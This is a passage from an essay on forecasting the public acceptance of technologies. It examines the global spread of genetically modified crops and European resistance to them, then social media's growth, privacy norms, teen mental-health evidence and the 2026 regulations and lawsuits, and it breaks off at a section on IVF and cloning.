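| Cotton | 11 | 22.7 |
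| Rapeseed (canola) | 25 | 10.8 |
| Potatoes | 2 | under 1.7 |

The maize estimate counts some land twice, because farmers now often buy both traits in one seed. Soya and cotton far exceeded the estimates, in soya's case partly because the world now grows much more of it. Rapeseed fell short, and the EU, China and India are among the big producers that grow no modified rapeseed commercially.

Buyers' resistance also limited the market in the Americas for modified crops that people eat directly, such as potatoes and wheat. North American farmers planted about 20,000 hectares of Bt potatoes in 1998, and James reported that they were satisfied with them. Monsanto withdrew the potato in 2001, after fast-food chains and processors stopped buying it. In 2004 it also shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat, because American growers feared that Europe and Japan would refuse their exports. Most modified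 soya and maize, by contrast, becomes animal feed, oil, sweetener or fuel.

### Forecasts of a collapse

In May 1999 Timothy Ramey, an American analyst at Deutsche Bank, advised investors to sell shares in seed companies in a report titled *GMOs are dead* (GMO stands for genetically modified organism). According to edie's *European bank warns against investing in GMOs*, he expected investors to start treating genetically modified crops as a pariah. Ramey thought the crops were safe and good for the environment, but he pointed out that people could say the same of nuclear power.

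In July, Deutsche Bank (1999) followed with a report on the chemical company DuPont, noting that Nestlé and Unilever had already banned modified ingredients from their products and that buyers had begun to pay a premium for unmodified soybeans. Farmers Weekly's *Sell GM shares, warns major bank* (1999) reported that the bank's analysts expected a two-tier market, with modified crops at a discount. In December another bank, Credit Suisse First Boston, also compared the crops with nuclear power, observing that "no one is building new nuclear plants today," according to IATP, an American farm-policy institute.

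Ramey made one testable prediction. The industry expected farmers to plant more than 140 million acres of genetically modified crops in 2001, and he called that figure "clearly at risk". He was narrowly right, since farmers planted about 130 million acres that year, but they passed 140 million the next. In 1999, the year of his warning, the world area grew by 44 per cent (James, 1999, *Global Review of Commercialized Transgenic Crops*).

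The bank expected American shoppers to follow European ones. It had some evidence for this, since large food companies sell in both markets. But Nestlé and Unilever could change their European recipes without changing their American ones, and farmers had other customers. The premium for unmodified soya lasted, but only in a niche market. The bank extrapolated too far from a real change in one place and time, as Danish road forecasters did when they mistook a slump in traffic for a permanent decline.

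### Where the crops spread

The world area of genetically modified crops rose from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to 27.8 million in 1998, and to a record 216.0 million in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. The table below combines James's 1998 figures with 2024 figures from AgbioInvestor's *Total GM Crop Areas Increased in 2024* (2025) and Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops*.

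| Million hectares | 1998 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 20.5 | 75.4 |
| Brazil | none approved | 67.9 |
| Argentina | 4.3 | 23.8 |
| Canada | 2.8 | 11.7 |
| European Union | 0.02 | under 0.1 |
| World | 27.8 | 209.8 |

ISAAA counts about 9 million more hectares for 2024, mainly because its figures for some countries, including the United States, are higher. By either count, the four largest growers in the Americas have more than four-fifths of the total. Growth has slowed to about 2 per cent a year since 2018. Inf'OGM, a French news site critical of the crops, says this is because few countries have newly allowed them. Another cause is that modified varieties already fill about 90 per cent or more of the land under these crops in the main growing countries. The fastest growth in 2025 was in China, where the area rose by 79 per cent after the government let farmers plant modified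 maize and soya.

A legal ban doesn't always stop farmers from planting genetically modified crops. James expected Brazilian farmers to start growing genetically modified soybeans in 1999, but consumer and environmental groups blocked the approval in court. Farmers in the south smuggled soybeans from Argentina and planted them anyway. The government legalised the harvest in 2003 and passed a permanent law in 2005.

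EU farmers may grow only one modified crop, a Bt maize called MON810. Spain has grown Bt maize since 1998 and has about 95 per cent of the EU's modified crop area, according to Guerrero (2025), *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, a report on Spain for the US agriculture department.

Europe's refusal hardly affects the world total. The EU grows very roughly 20 million hectares of maize, rapeseed and soya. If modified seed covered nine-tenths of that, the 2025 total would have been 234 million hectares instead of 216 million:

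216 + 0.9 × 20 = 234

Europe's refusal therefore reduced the world area by about 8 per cent at most, and probably by less, since Bt maize is profitable only where the caterpillars are a serious pest. Forecasters could ignore European opinion and still predict the world area well, but their forecasts of European planting would have been almost entirely wrong.

### How Europe turned

In March 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease by eating beef from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"). Ministers had insisted for years that the beef was safe. Weeks later the EU approved imports of Monsanto's genetically modified soybeans, and the first shipments arrived that autumn. American traders had mixed the modified beans with ordinary ones, so food companies could not easily tell shoppers which products contained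 modified soy.

The EU's approval system gave objectors many chances to stop a product. A company applied through one member state, which passed the application to the European Commission and the other 14 governments. Each government had a national committee assess it, and then the governments voted. Even after EU approval, a government could still obstruct a crop. France sponsored a Bt maize, let farmers plant about 2,000 hectares of it in 1998, and held a public consensus conference in June. In September its highest administrative court suspended sales. By the end of 1998, Austria and Luxembourg had banned Bt maize, Greece had banned a modified rapeseed, and Britain, France and Denmark had declared partial moratoriums.

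From 1996 two British supermarket chains sold purée made from genetically modified tomatoes. The cans were clearly labelled and cost less by weight than ordinary purée, and they sold well. In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a scientist at a Scottish research institute, said on television that modified potatoes had harmed his rats. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, later judged his experiments flawed, but by then newspapers had campaigned against "Frankenstein foods" for months. During 1999 the big chains promised to remove modified ingredients from their own brands, and the purée went off sale.

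In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block all new approvals of genetically modified crops until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The EU approved none between October 1998 and May 2004. Its new rules required a label on any food with an ingredient that was more than 0.9 per cent genetically modified, including oils in which no laboratory could detect the modification. Most manufacturers switched ingredients to avoid the label.

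Meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate modified feed need no label, and Europe imports millions of tonnes of modified soya to feed its livestock. Europeans therefore accept a large amount of the technology in a form they don't see. It is hard to compare what shoppers say about modified food with what they buy, because most have never seen a modified product and an ordinary one side by side with prices.

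The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the EU's halt in approvals. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the halt had caused undue delay and that bans in six member states lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not rule on whether the crops were safe, or on the EU's right to require approval. By then the EU was again approving imports. The ruling barely changed what European farmers grew. France banned MON810 maize in 2008, and Germany did the same in 2009. In 2015 the EU let governments forbid cultivation for reasons other than safety, such as land use or farm policy, and within months 17 countries and four regions had opted out.

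### What Europeans told pollsters

Eurobarometer, the European Commission's polling programme, has asked about biotechnology since 1991. One recurring question asked whether "biotechnology or genetic engineering" would improve people's way of life over the next 20 years, make things worse or have no effect. Optimism fell during the 1990s to its lowest point in 1999, then recovered. In 2010, 53 per cent expected a positive effect and 20 per cent a negative one.

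Opinion of modified food did not recover. The surveys of 1996 and 1999 asked about using biotechnology to make foods "higher in protein, keep longer or change the taste", and support fell in most countries between the two. In 2010 the pollsters read out a list of statements about modified food:

- 61 per cent disagreed that its development should be encouraged, and 23 per cent agreed
- 59 per cent disagreed that it was safe for their own and their family's health
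- 70 per cent agreed that it was "fundamentally unnatural"

The wording changed between surveys, and only the earlier question's examples mentioned benefits, so these figures can't show exactly how far support fell.

James's view that opponents lacked understanding has some support. When surveyed in the 1990s, only about a third of Europeans knew that ordinary tomatoes, and not just modified ones, contain genes. But knowledge alone does not explain the opposition, since Danes were relatively well informed and also relatively hostile, while the less informed Spaniards were more favourable.

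Americans gave similar answers later. In 2015 the Pew Research Center found that 57 per cent of American adults thought modified foods were generally unsafe to eat and 37 per cent thought them safe. Pew's question differs from Eurobarometer's, but the totals are close enough to cast doubt on the idea that attitudes alone explain the divergence. By 2015 American farmers were planting modified seed on more than 90 per cent of their soya and maize land.

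The US Food and Drug Administration decided in 1992 that modified foods needed no special label, so most Americans were eating them before they had an opinion about them. Disclosure became compulsory nationwide only in 2022. In Europe, opinion worsened before most farmers could buy the seed, and governments and supermarkets acted on it while rejecting the crops would still cause little disruption. Sweden and Italy differed in a similar way when they voted on nuclear power, because Sweden already depended on reactors much more than Italy did.

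### Testing the rival causes

Farm protection, the explanation American exporters preferred, accounts for only part of European resistance. Ramey thought some of the resistance came from a wish to keep farming labour-intensive, and higher yields were no use to a world "drowning in too much grain". However, the United States had the same surplus, and its farmers were planting modified maize while asking Congress for $6–8 billion in aid. Blocking new maize varieties helped European growers by keeping out American maize. But the EU went on importing modified soya, and the halt hurt European companies such as Novartis and Zeneca, which were among the leaders in the technology.

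Distrust of regulators fits the difference between Europe and the United States better. Americans had food scares in the 1990s, but no disaster in which officials had vouched for the food. After BSE, European officials who called a new food safe reminded people of those who had vouched for beef. Austria does not fit this explanation well. It reported its first BSE case only in 2001, but in 1997 more than a million Austrians, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against genetic engineering in food and farming. The British, who had suffered most from BSE, were still buying genetically modified tomato purée at the time. Distrust made opposition easier to mobilise, but some people were already opposed.

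Shoppers on both continents got no visible benefit from the first crops, so the lack of benefit can't by itself explain the difference either. Its effect depended on whether people had a choice. A British shopper who read about Pusztai's rats had nothing to lose by avoiding modified soya, and a supermarket manager had nothing to lose by removing it. The tomato purée suggests that a lower price could win some buyers if nobody had frightened them. When Eurobarometer asked in 2005 what might persuade people to buy modified food, better health and fewer pesticide residues were popular answers and a lower price was not. People may understate the importance of price when they talk to pollsters, but the companies had no health benefit to offer.

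Also, in Europe, fifteen national committees, several courts and a handful of supermarket chains could each stop a product, and campaigners needed to win over only some of them. In the United States, a company had to satisfy three federal agencies, which mostly judged the product rather than the method that made it. The most likely explanation is that reassurance no longer worked after BSE, labels and supermarkets gave people a way to act on their doubts, and the approval system let a minority of governments block a product for all the others.

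### Changed values or old ones

A technology can lose public acceptance because people's values change or because it conflicts with values they already hold. Sales data can look the same in both cases. European opposition to genetically modified crops seems to come mainly from a conflict with existing values.

Europeans had objected to similar farming methods before any modified crop was on sale. The European Community banned growth hormones in beef cattle during the 1980s and applied the ban to imports from 1989. The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO and won in 1998, but the EU kept it. The EU also barred a genetically engineered hormone that makes cows give more milk, which American farmers began using in 1994. In both disputes, Europeans insisted that food should be natural, that buyers should know how farmers produced it, and that regulators should not wait for proof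 of harm. The Community wrote its first law on releasing modified organisms into the environment in 1990, six years before the soybeans arrived.

The polls also fit this reading. European optimism about biotechnology recovered after 1999 while views of modified food stayed poor, and respondents consistently judged medical uses of the same science more favorably than food uses. A general turn against technology or genetics would have kept optimism low.

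Swiss voters made the same distinction. In June 1998 two-thirds of them rejected a ban on genetically modifying animals and releasing modified plants, though polls a few months earlier had shown an even split. James credited scientists who had explained the facts frankly, and concluded that open discussion could change public opinion. But the ban would also have restricted medical research, and the country's large drug companies had warned that this research would suffer. In 2005 the Swiss voted on genetically modified crops alone, and 56 per cent backed a five-year moratorium on growing them, which parliament has repeatedly extended.

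There is some evidence that values did shift. After BSE, the EU wrote the precautionary principle, which allows regulators to act before the science is certain, into its general food law of 2002. In 2006 it adopted much stricter rules for industrial chemicals. These laws cover much more than genetically modified crops, which suggests a wider concern for safety. BSE probably led people to give more weight to safety and openness. But the underlying values were older than the crisis, since the hormone ban came before it.

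In 1995, a forecaster who had followed the beef dispute could have asked whether the same countries would object to modified maize for the same reasons, even though BSE's effect on people and Pusztai's television interview were unpredictable.

### The 2026 law on gene editing

Gene editing has reopened the European debate over modified crops. It changes a plant's DNA at a chosen point, often without leaving a gene from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the existing rules for modified organisms covered gene-edited plants, and in 2023 the European Commission proposed loosening those rules. Parliament gave final approval on 17 June 2026. According to the Commission, Regulation 2026/1388 came into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then the old rules cover every edited plant, and the Commission still has to write the detailed procedures.

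Under the regulation, edited plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as ordinary crops once authorities have verified them. Plants with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment and authorisation under the existing rules. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* reports that, at Parliament's request, herbicide-tolerant plants and plants that produce insecticide can't qualify as ordinary crops. The two traits that made the first generation of crops successful in the Americas therefore remain under strict control in Europe, even in edited plants.

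Parliament gave drought, pests, pesticide use and dependence on imports as its reasons, and these concerns have gained weight since the 1990s. GMWatch's *Review 606*, from a British campaign site that opposes the crops, points to industry lobbying, Brexit and the rise of the far right, but acknowledges that the industry has failed to undo the restrictions on older crops. Public demand seems to have played little part, since in 2019 only about one European in five had heard of gene editing and most people therefore had no opinion of it that could change.

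Most will not find out about it while shopping, either, because food from plants in the lighter category needs no label. The seed must be labelled and listed in a public database, and organic farmers may not use it, according to Lithuania's Ministry of Environment's *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques*. In *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026), ARGE Gentechnik-frei objects to the lack of food labels on behalf of Austrian producers of food without genetic engineering, whose business depends on being able to tell the two apart. American regulators also chose not to require food labels in 1992, before most shoppers had formed a view, whereas Europe is making that choice after 30 years of argument and with organised opponents.

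Slovakia has asked the Court of Justice to review the law, and a German association of organic plant breeders and others have sued in the EU's General Court. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reported on 23 September 2026 that both courts had published the cases. Supermarkets can still refuse gene-edited food under the law, as they refused modified soya in 1999, if they can identify it.

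## Social media

European supermarkets took modified soya off their shelves, and few shoppers missed it. Social media lost much of its public approval too, but people kept using it, often for hours a day. (Social media are websites and apps such as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok, where people post messages, pictures or videos and look at what others have posted.)

Around 2010, technology executives expected social media to reach billions of people, and some political scientists hoped it would help citizens bring down dictators. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, claimed that people had become comfortable sharing personal information widely. This was in effect a forecast about values, which forecasters rarely make. The executives were right about the number of users, but the predictions about dictators and privacy mostly failed, and hardly anyone foresaw how unpopular the companies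 would become.

### A billion users

Facebook had more than 350 million users by January 2010, according to *Facebook CEO* (2010), a trade-press article. It had announced that figure on 1 December 2009, and it announced 500 million 232 days later. At that pace, the next 500 million users would take:

500 ÷ (150 ÷ 232) ≈ 773 days

A forecaster who extended the trend line of Facebook's user numbers would have expected a billion users at the start of September 2012, and Facebook reached a billion on 14 September. Mark Zuckerberg had told an advertising festival in June 2010 that a billion was almost guaranteed. The total passed two billion in 2017 and three billion in 2023.

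In January 2014 Cannarella and Spechler, two Princeton researchers, modelled Facebook use as an infectious disease that people catch from their friends and recover from, by losing interest, when their friends do. They fitted the model to the collapse of MySpace, an earlier social network, and predicted that Facebook would lose 80 per cent of its peak user base between 2015 and 2017. Facebook's user numbers were still rising at the end of 2017.

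Social media is free, so the affordable share, one of the factors multiplied in the first section, was close to 1 among people with a phone and a connection. Cheap smartphones kept enlarging the market. Forecasters could ignore public acceptance and still get the numbers right, as with Kahn and Wiener's forecasts of computers.

### Liberation technology

In *Liberation Technology* (2010), the Stanford political scientist Larry Diamond used that term for digital tools that can expand political, social and economic freedom, and collected cases in which they seemed to have done so. In the Philippines in 2001, text messages helped gather more than a million protesters within four days, and President Joseph Estrada fell. In Malaysia, where the ruling coalition controlled the newspapers and broadcasters, an online paper called Malaysiakini reported scandals that they would not cover. In 2008 the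 coalition lost its two-thirds majority in parliament for the first time since independence.

Diamond's boldest prediction concerned Iran, where the government had crushed huge protests over the 2009 election. He wrote that the internet had given Iranians the knowledge and ability to organise that "will eventually bring down autocracy in Iran". The government put down mass protests again in 2019 and 2022, but the forecast set no deadline, so it cannot be scored as a failure.

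His judgement of Malaysia was better. He thought the country might be closer to a democratic breakthrough than at any time in four decades, and the ruling coalition lost power in 2018. However, he had also written that politics would be the main cause of any transition, and a huge corruption scandal at a state investment fund was a major cause of the coalition's defeat.

Diamond described 50,000 internet police in China and a quarter of a million people paid to post comments favouring the government, but he thought there was too much communication for the state to monitor and censor it all. His forecast of social media's impact depended on a forecast about capability, because it assumed that censorship would continue to need so many people. Chinese companies have since automated much of the filtering, so a large volume of messages protects users less than it did.

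Diamond's view of "liberation technology" was more cautious than the phrase suggests. He recalled that Victorians had expected the telegraph to bring peace, and he warned of echo chambers, hate-mongering and surveillance. He concluded that people, organisations and governments would decide the outcome. Hope for the technology grew after the Arab uprisings of 2011. The publisher's description of Diamond and Plattner's later book, *Liberation Technology*, refers to Egypt's "Facebook revolution".

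The book also included a contribution from Evgeny Morozov, the best-known dissenter. In *The Net Delusion* (2011), Morozov argued that authoritarian governments would use the internet for propaganda, censorship and surveillance, and that entertainment might distract citizens from politics. He doubted that Twitter mattered much in Iran, where an analytics firm counted only about 19,000 accounts before the 2009 election. Tunisia's president fled within days of the publication of *The Net Delusion*, which made Morozov look wrong for a while.

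Later events supported Morozov. Egypt's army removed the elected president in 2013, and Tunisia's president suspended parliament in 2021. Freedom House, an American organisation whose reports Diamond cited, judged that internet freedom declined worldwide in each of the 15 years to 2025. These events don't show that the internet strengthened dictators, since democracy was retreating for other reasons too. But Morozov was right that governments would learn to use the same tools as protesters.

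Changed values explain little of this failure. The Arab Barometer, a long-running survey, still finds that most people in most of the countries it covers prefer democracy to other systems, although many doubt that it is good for the economy. The protesters' aims don't seem to have changed much. Their governments kept control of the police, the army and the telephone networks.

### Zuckerberg's forecast about privacy

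In December 2009 Facebook made status updates open to the entire web by default, according to the computer-security news site Dark Reading. When an interviewer asked Zuckerberg about privacy at an awards ceremony in San Francisco on 8 January 2010, he replied that people had become comfortable sharing more information, "more openly and with more people", and that this social norm had evolved over time. He said Facebook's role was to keep its system up to date with current norms.

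Zuckerberg did not declare the age of privacy over, although headlines reported that he had. But he did treat the change in people's expectations of privacy as lasting. According to ITPro's *Facebook's Zuckerberg says people don't expect web privacy*, he said that Facebook had flourished because he had predicted this change when the site was still an idea. If so, he had built the company on a forecast that public values would change.

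Critics replied that Facebook was creating the norm it claimed to follow. *We Decided That These Would Be the Social Norms Now*, a 2010 post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, takes its title from another remark Zuckerberg made in the same interview. José van Dijck, a Dutch media scholar, argued in 2013 that sharing had replaced privacy as the norm. *Facebook and the Imperative of Sharing*, a review of van Dijck's book, adds that Facebook's dominance gave it influence over how people saw privacy online. A company with hundreds of millions of users can make its own forecast come partly true by changing a default setting.

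Early behaviour seemed to support Zuckerberg. Facebook said that about 35 per cent of users changed their privacy settings when it prompted them in December 2009, so roughly 65 per cent accepted the more open ones. The researcher danah boyd doubted that all of these users knew what they had accepted. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, alleged that the 2009 change had made information public that users had marked as private, and that Facebook had not warned them. Facebook settled and agreed to outside privacy audits for 20 years.

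From April 2021, Apple required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. Previously, apps could track users unless they found a setting to stop it. A year later Flurry, an analytics firm, found that about 25 per cent of users worldwide had agreed. AppsFlyer, an advertising measurement firm, put the figure at 46 per cent of those who saw the question. By either measure most people refused, and Meta (Facebook's name since 2021) expected the change to reduce its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion.

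Lawmakers also moved against Zuckerberg's forecast. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, with fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. California passed its own privacy law the same year, and 56 per cent of its voters approved a stricter one in 2020. The European regulation replaced a 1995 directive, so Europeans cared enough about privacy to legislate before Facebook existed.

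American surveys suggest that concern about privacy was equally stable. In 1990, 79 per cent of Americans told the Harris poll that they were concerned about threats to their privacy. In 2019 the Pew Research Center found that 79 per cent were concerned about how companies used their data. The questions differ, so the matching figures are a coincidence, but they don't suggest that Americans came to value privacy much less.

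People seldom pay for privacy. When Meta offered Europeans a version of its apps without targeted advertising for about €10 a month in 2023, very few subscribed. People accept tracking when avoiding it takes money or effort, even though they refuse it when refusing is free. They seem to still value privacy but give it low priority.

Zuckerberg had mistaken a change in behaviour for a change in values. The FAA made much the same error when it assumed Americans would accept sonic booms. In March 2019 Zuckerberg published a new forecast that communication would move towards private, encrypted services.

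### Less approval, no less use

In 2015, 71 per cent of Americans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country. By 2019, 50 per cent did, and the share who saw a negative effect had risen from 17 to 33 per cent, according to the Benton Institute's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies’ impact*, which summarises a Pew survey. Democrats were only 10 points more likely than Republicans to see a positive effect.

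The question covered all technology companies, including makers of phones and computers. When Pew asked about social media alone in 2020, 64 per cent of Americans said it had a mostly negative effect on the way things were going in the country.

Pew found that the share of American adults using at least one social media site rose from 65 per cent in 2015 to 72 per cent in 2019, even as approval of technology companies fell by 21 points.

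People judge social media less harshly when they consider their own lives. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) asked 2,177 American adults how various technologies had affected them personally:

| Effect on own life | Positive (%) | Negative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 72 | 5 |
| The internet | 72 | 8 |
| Smartphones | 65 | 13 |
| Television | 55 | 9 |
| Social media | 35 | 30 |

A further 32 per cent said that social media had been neither good nor bad for them. Of the technologies in the survey, only AI had a similarly small lead of positive over negative answers. Like social media, AI is widely used but has low approval.

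People may keep using a free app they dislike because others still use it, so their continued use does not disprove polls in which they say they dislike it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American students how much money they would need to give up an app for four weeks. On average, students wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if their fellow students stayed, but would pay $28 and $10 respectively for everyone to leave together.

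Going by these answers, a student can use TikTok every day and sincerely wish it didn't exist. Both the stated and the revealed preference are real, but they concern different choices. A student who quits alone misses what friends are talking about, while a law or a school rule could take everyone off the app at once.

Habit also matters. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) estimates that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of the time people spend on social media. On that estimate, people choose the rest in the ordinary sense, so it would be wrong to treat all heavy use as compulsion.

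### How much does it harm teenagers?

The strongest objection to social media now concerns children. In the US government's survey of high-school students, the share of girls who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36 per cent in 2011 to 57 per cent in 2021. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, blames smartphones and social media, which spread among teenagers during those years. Critics reply that many other things changed in the same period, that the rise was much weaker in some countries where teenagers use the same apps, and that unhappiness may lead teenagers to use their phones more.

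The two sides have examined some of the same data. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed surveys of 355,358 teenagers. They found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, since a correlation is the square root of the share of variation explained:

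√0.004 ≈ 0.063

Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2022) replied that this average combined television with social media, and boys with girls. For girls' social media use alone, they found a correlation of about 0.20.

To see the size of the disagreement, suppose that half of all teenagers are heavy users of social media and half are unhappy. With a correlation of 0.06, 53 per cent of heavy users would be unhappy, against 47 per cent of the others. With a correlation of 0.20, the figures would be 60 and 40 per cent. The larger gap would matter a great deal to a health minister if social media caused all of it, but a correlation can't show how much of the gap social media caused.

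Experiments are better at showing cause and effect. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks. A larger study, published in 2025, had people leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 election. Facebook reached American colleges at different dates between 2004 and 2006, and *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared students before and after it arrived. Ferguson (2024) averaged the results of 27 experiments.

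| Study | What changed | Effect on well-being or mental health (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 | Four weeks off Facebook | 0.09 better |
| Braghieri and colleagues | Facebook arrived at a college | 0.085 worse |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2025 | Six weeks off Facebook | 0.06 better |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2025 | Six weeks off Instagram | 0.04 better |
| Ferguson | Average of 27 experiments in reducing use | 0.09 better, but not distinguishable from zero |

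These results differ less than the public argument suggests. An improvement of 0.09 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile of well-being. Ferguson considers this effect too small and uncertain to count as evidence of harm. Haidt and his collaborator Zach Rausch object that the average includes experiments lasting only a day or so, in which people may feel worse because they miss the app, and that longer experiments show larger benefits.

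Haidt also argues that such experiments miss most of the harm, because a teenager who quits alone still has friends who are looking at their phones. The students' answers about TikTok suggest that this is at least plausible. However, a committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that research did not show that social media changed adolescents' health at the population level. The table covers mostly adults and college students, so it provides little evidence about 13-year-olds, whom the new laws are meant to protect.

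### Australia's age limit

Australia passed a law in November 2024 that requires platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. It has been in force since 10 December 2025. Companies that fail to comply face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but there are no fines for children or parents. A YouGov poll shortly before the vote found 77 per cent of Australians in favour.

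The first results are weak. Australia's internet regulator, eSafety, found that more than eight in ten teenagers were still using social media three months later, and blamed the companies' ineffective age checks. Most children aged 10 to 15 used it as often as before, and their parents knew less about what they were doing, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026). The share of children with their own account fell from 52 to 42 per cent, with clear reductions on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok, according to Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026). Many children presumably watched without logging in or borrowed someone else's account.

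A smaller study in JAMA Pediatrics had similar results. Researchers surveyed 136 Australians aged 14 and 15 in July 2026. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) reported that 57 of them had lost an account because of the law, but 105 had kept or created at least one. Their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024. The sample was small and the two groups contained different people, so the study could have missed a modest decline.

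Meta's own figures make Australia's ban look more effective. The company said it had barred 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts belonging to under-16s, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). But one child can have several accounts and open another after losing one, so we can't tell from this number how many children left the platforms.

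Teenagers can evade the age limit by lying about their age, much as Brazilian farmers evaded the ban on modified soybeans, whereas no one can run a reactor in secret. The Australian government compares the law with minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). On that view, the law could change what parents and schools consider normal even if many teenagers break it, but that change would take more than a year to see.

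Weak compliance also makes Australia's age limit a poor test of whether social media harms teenagers' mental health. If their mental health doesn't improve, Haidt's side can argue that they never stopped using the apps, and if it does, his critics can use the same argument to deny that the law was the cause.

The law also limits free expression. The discussion site Reddit has challenged it in Australia's highest court, where a government lawyer defended it in November 2026 as a modest and justified curb on political expression. Diamond had praised social media for giving young people a way into politics that their governments didn't control.

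### Other countries and the American courts

Other governments acted before Australia's results were in. By July 2026, more than 20 countries had introduced or proposed limits on children's use, and five had them in force (Hürriyet Daily News, *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children*). Since March, Brazil has required platforms to link the accounts of under-16s to those of their parents. The United Arab Emirates announced a ban for under-15s in June (Tusing, 2026, *UAE bans social media for under-15s*). Britain said the same month that it planned to keep under-16s off apps such as Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube (ABC News, 2026, *The UK is banning children's social media use*).

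In the United States, the pressure came mainly through the courts. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had committed thousands of violations in a case about children's mental health and sexual exploitation on its platforms, with penalties of $375 million. In August, the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to limit under-18s to 90 hours a month, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026).

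Also in March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and Meta appealed in July. A civil jury decides whether a company more likely than not harmed a particular person. Its verdict can be correct even if the average effect on teenagers is close to zero, because some people can still be badly harmed.

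Meta settled the largest case on 26 August. It agreed to pay 51 states and territories at least $12.1 billion over ten years, plus $5 billion if other large platforms adopt similar protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*. The minimum is about $1.2 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of Meta's 2024 revenue.

The changes to Meta's apps may matter more than the settlement money. Under-18s will have a daily limit of two hours and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). If other platforms accept similar terms, the limit will fall to one hour, which addresses the problem that nobody wants to be the only one to leave. A federal judge quickly approved the deal. Thousands of lawsuits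 by individuals and school districts continue, according to *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), by the privacy campaign group EPIC.

### Values, evidence or the product

The laws that restricted social media in 2026 rest on old values. Few people in 2010 would have said that companies should be free to harm children. Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act in 1998, six years before Facebook existed, and the states accused Meta of breaking it. Minimum ages for alcohol are much older.

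New information changed attitudes. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users without their consent. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, released internal research, including a slide that said Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such worries.

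Pew recorded its 21-point fall between 2015 and 2019, before Haugen released her documents, so their evidence about teenagers can't have started the decline. Privacy scandals and the arguments over false news in the 2016 election fit that period better. Concern about children came later and gave politicians a reason to act that both parties could support.

The product also changed. The Facebook that Zuckerberg described in 2010 mostly showed people what their friends had posted. In a 2025 judgment in the FTC's competition case against Meta, a federal court noted that Americans spent only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram looking at friends' posts. They spent most of the rest on videos and other posts that software had selected to hold their attention.

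The settlement targets that newer product. Meta must offer teenagers a feed that isn't personalised, hide like counts from them, stop sending them notifications at night and during school, and drop filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It doesn't have to stop them from posting or messaging friends. Someone who approved of social media in 2010 and supports these limits now may not have changed their values.

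Changes to the apps can't explain everything, because people in different countries judge the same apps differently. In a 2022 Pew survey of 19 countries, a median of 57 per cent said social media had been good for democracy, but 64 per cent of Americans said it had been bad. Americans' political quarrels probably account for much of that difference. Worry about children seems to depend much less on a country's politics, since age limits have spread to countries as different as Australia, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates.

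## In vitro fertilisation and human cloning

Social media companies lost much of the public's approval after most people had started using their apps. By contrast, scientists, doctors and theologians argued against in vitro fertilisation (IVF) during the 1970s, before it had produced a baby. Most Americans nevertheless favoured IVF within two weeks of the first birth. Human cloning drew similar warnings around 2000, and large majorities still reject it.

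### The warnings

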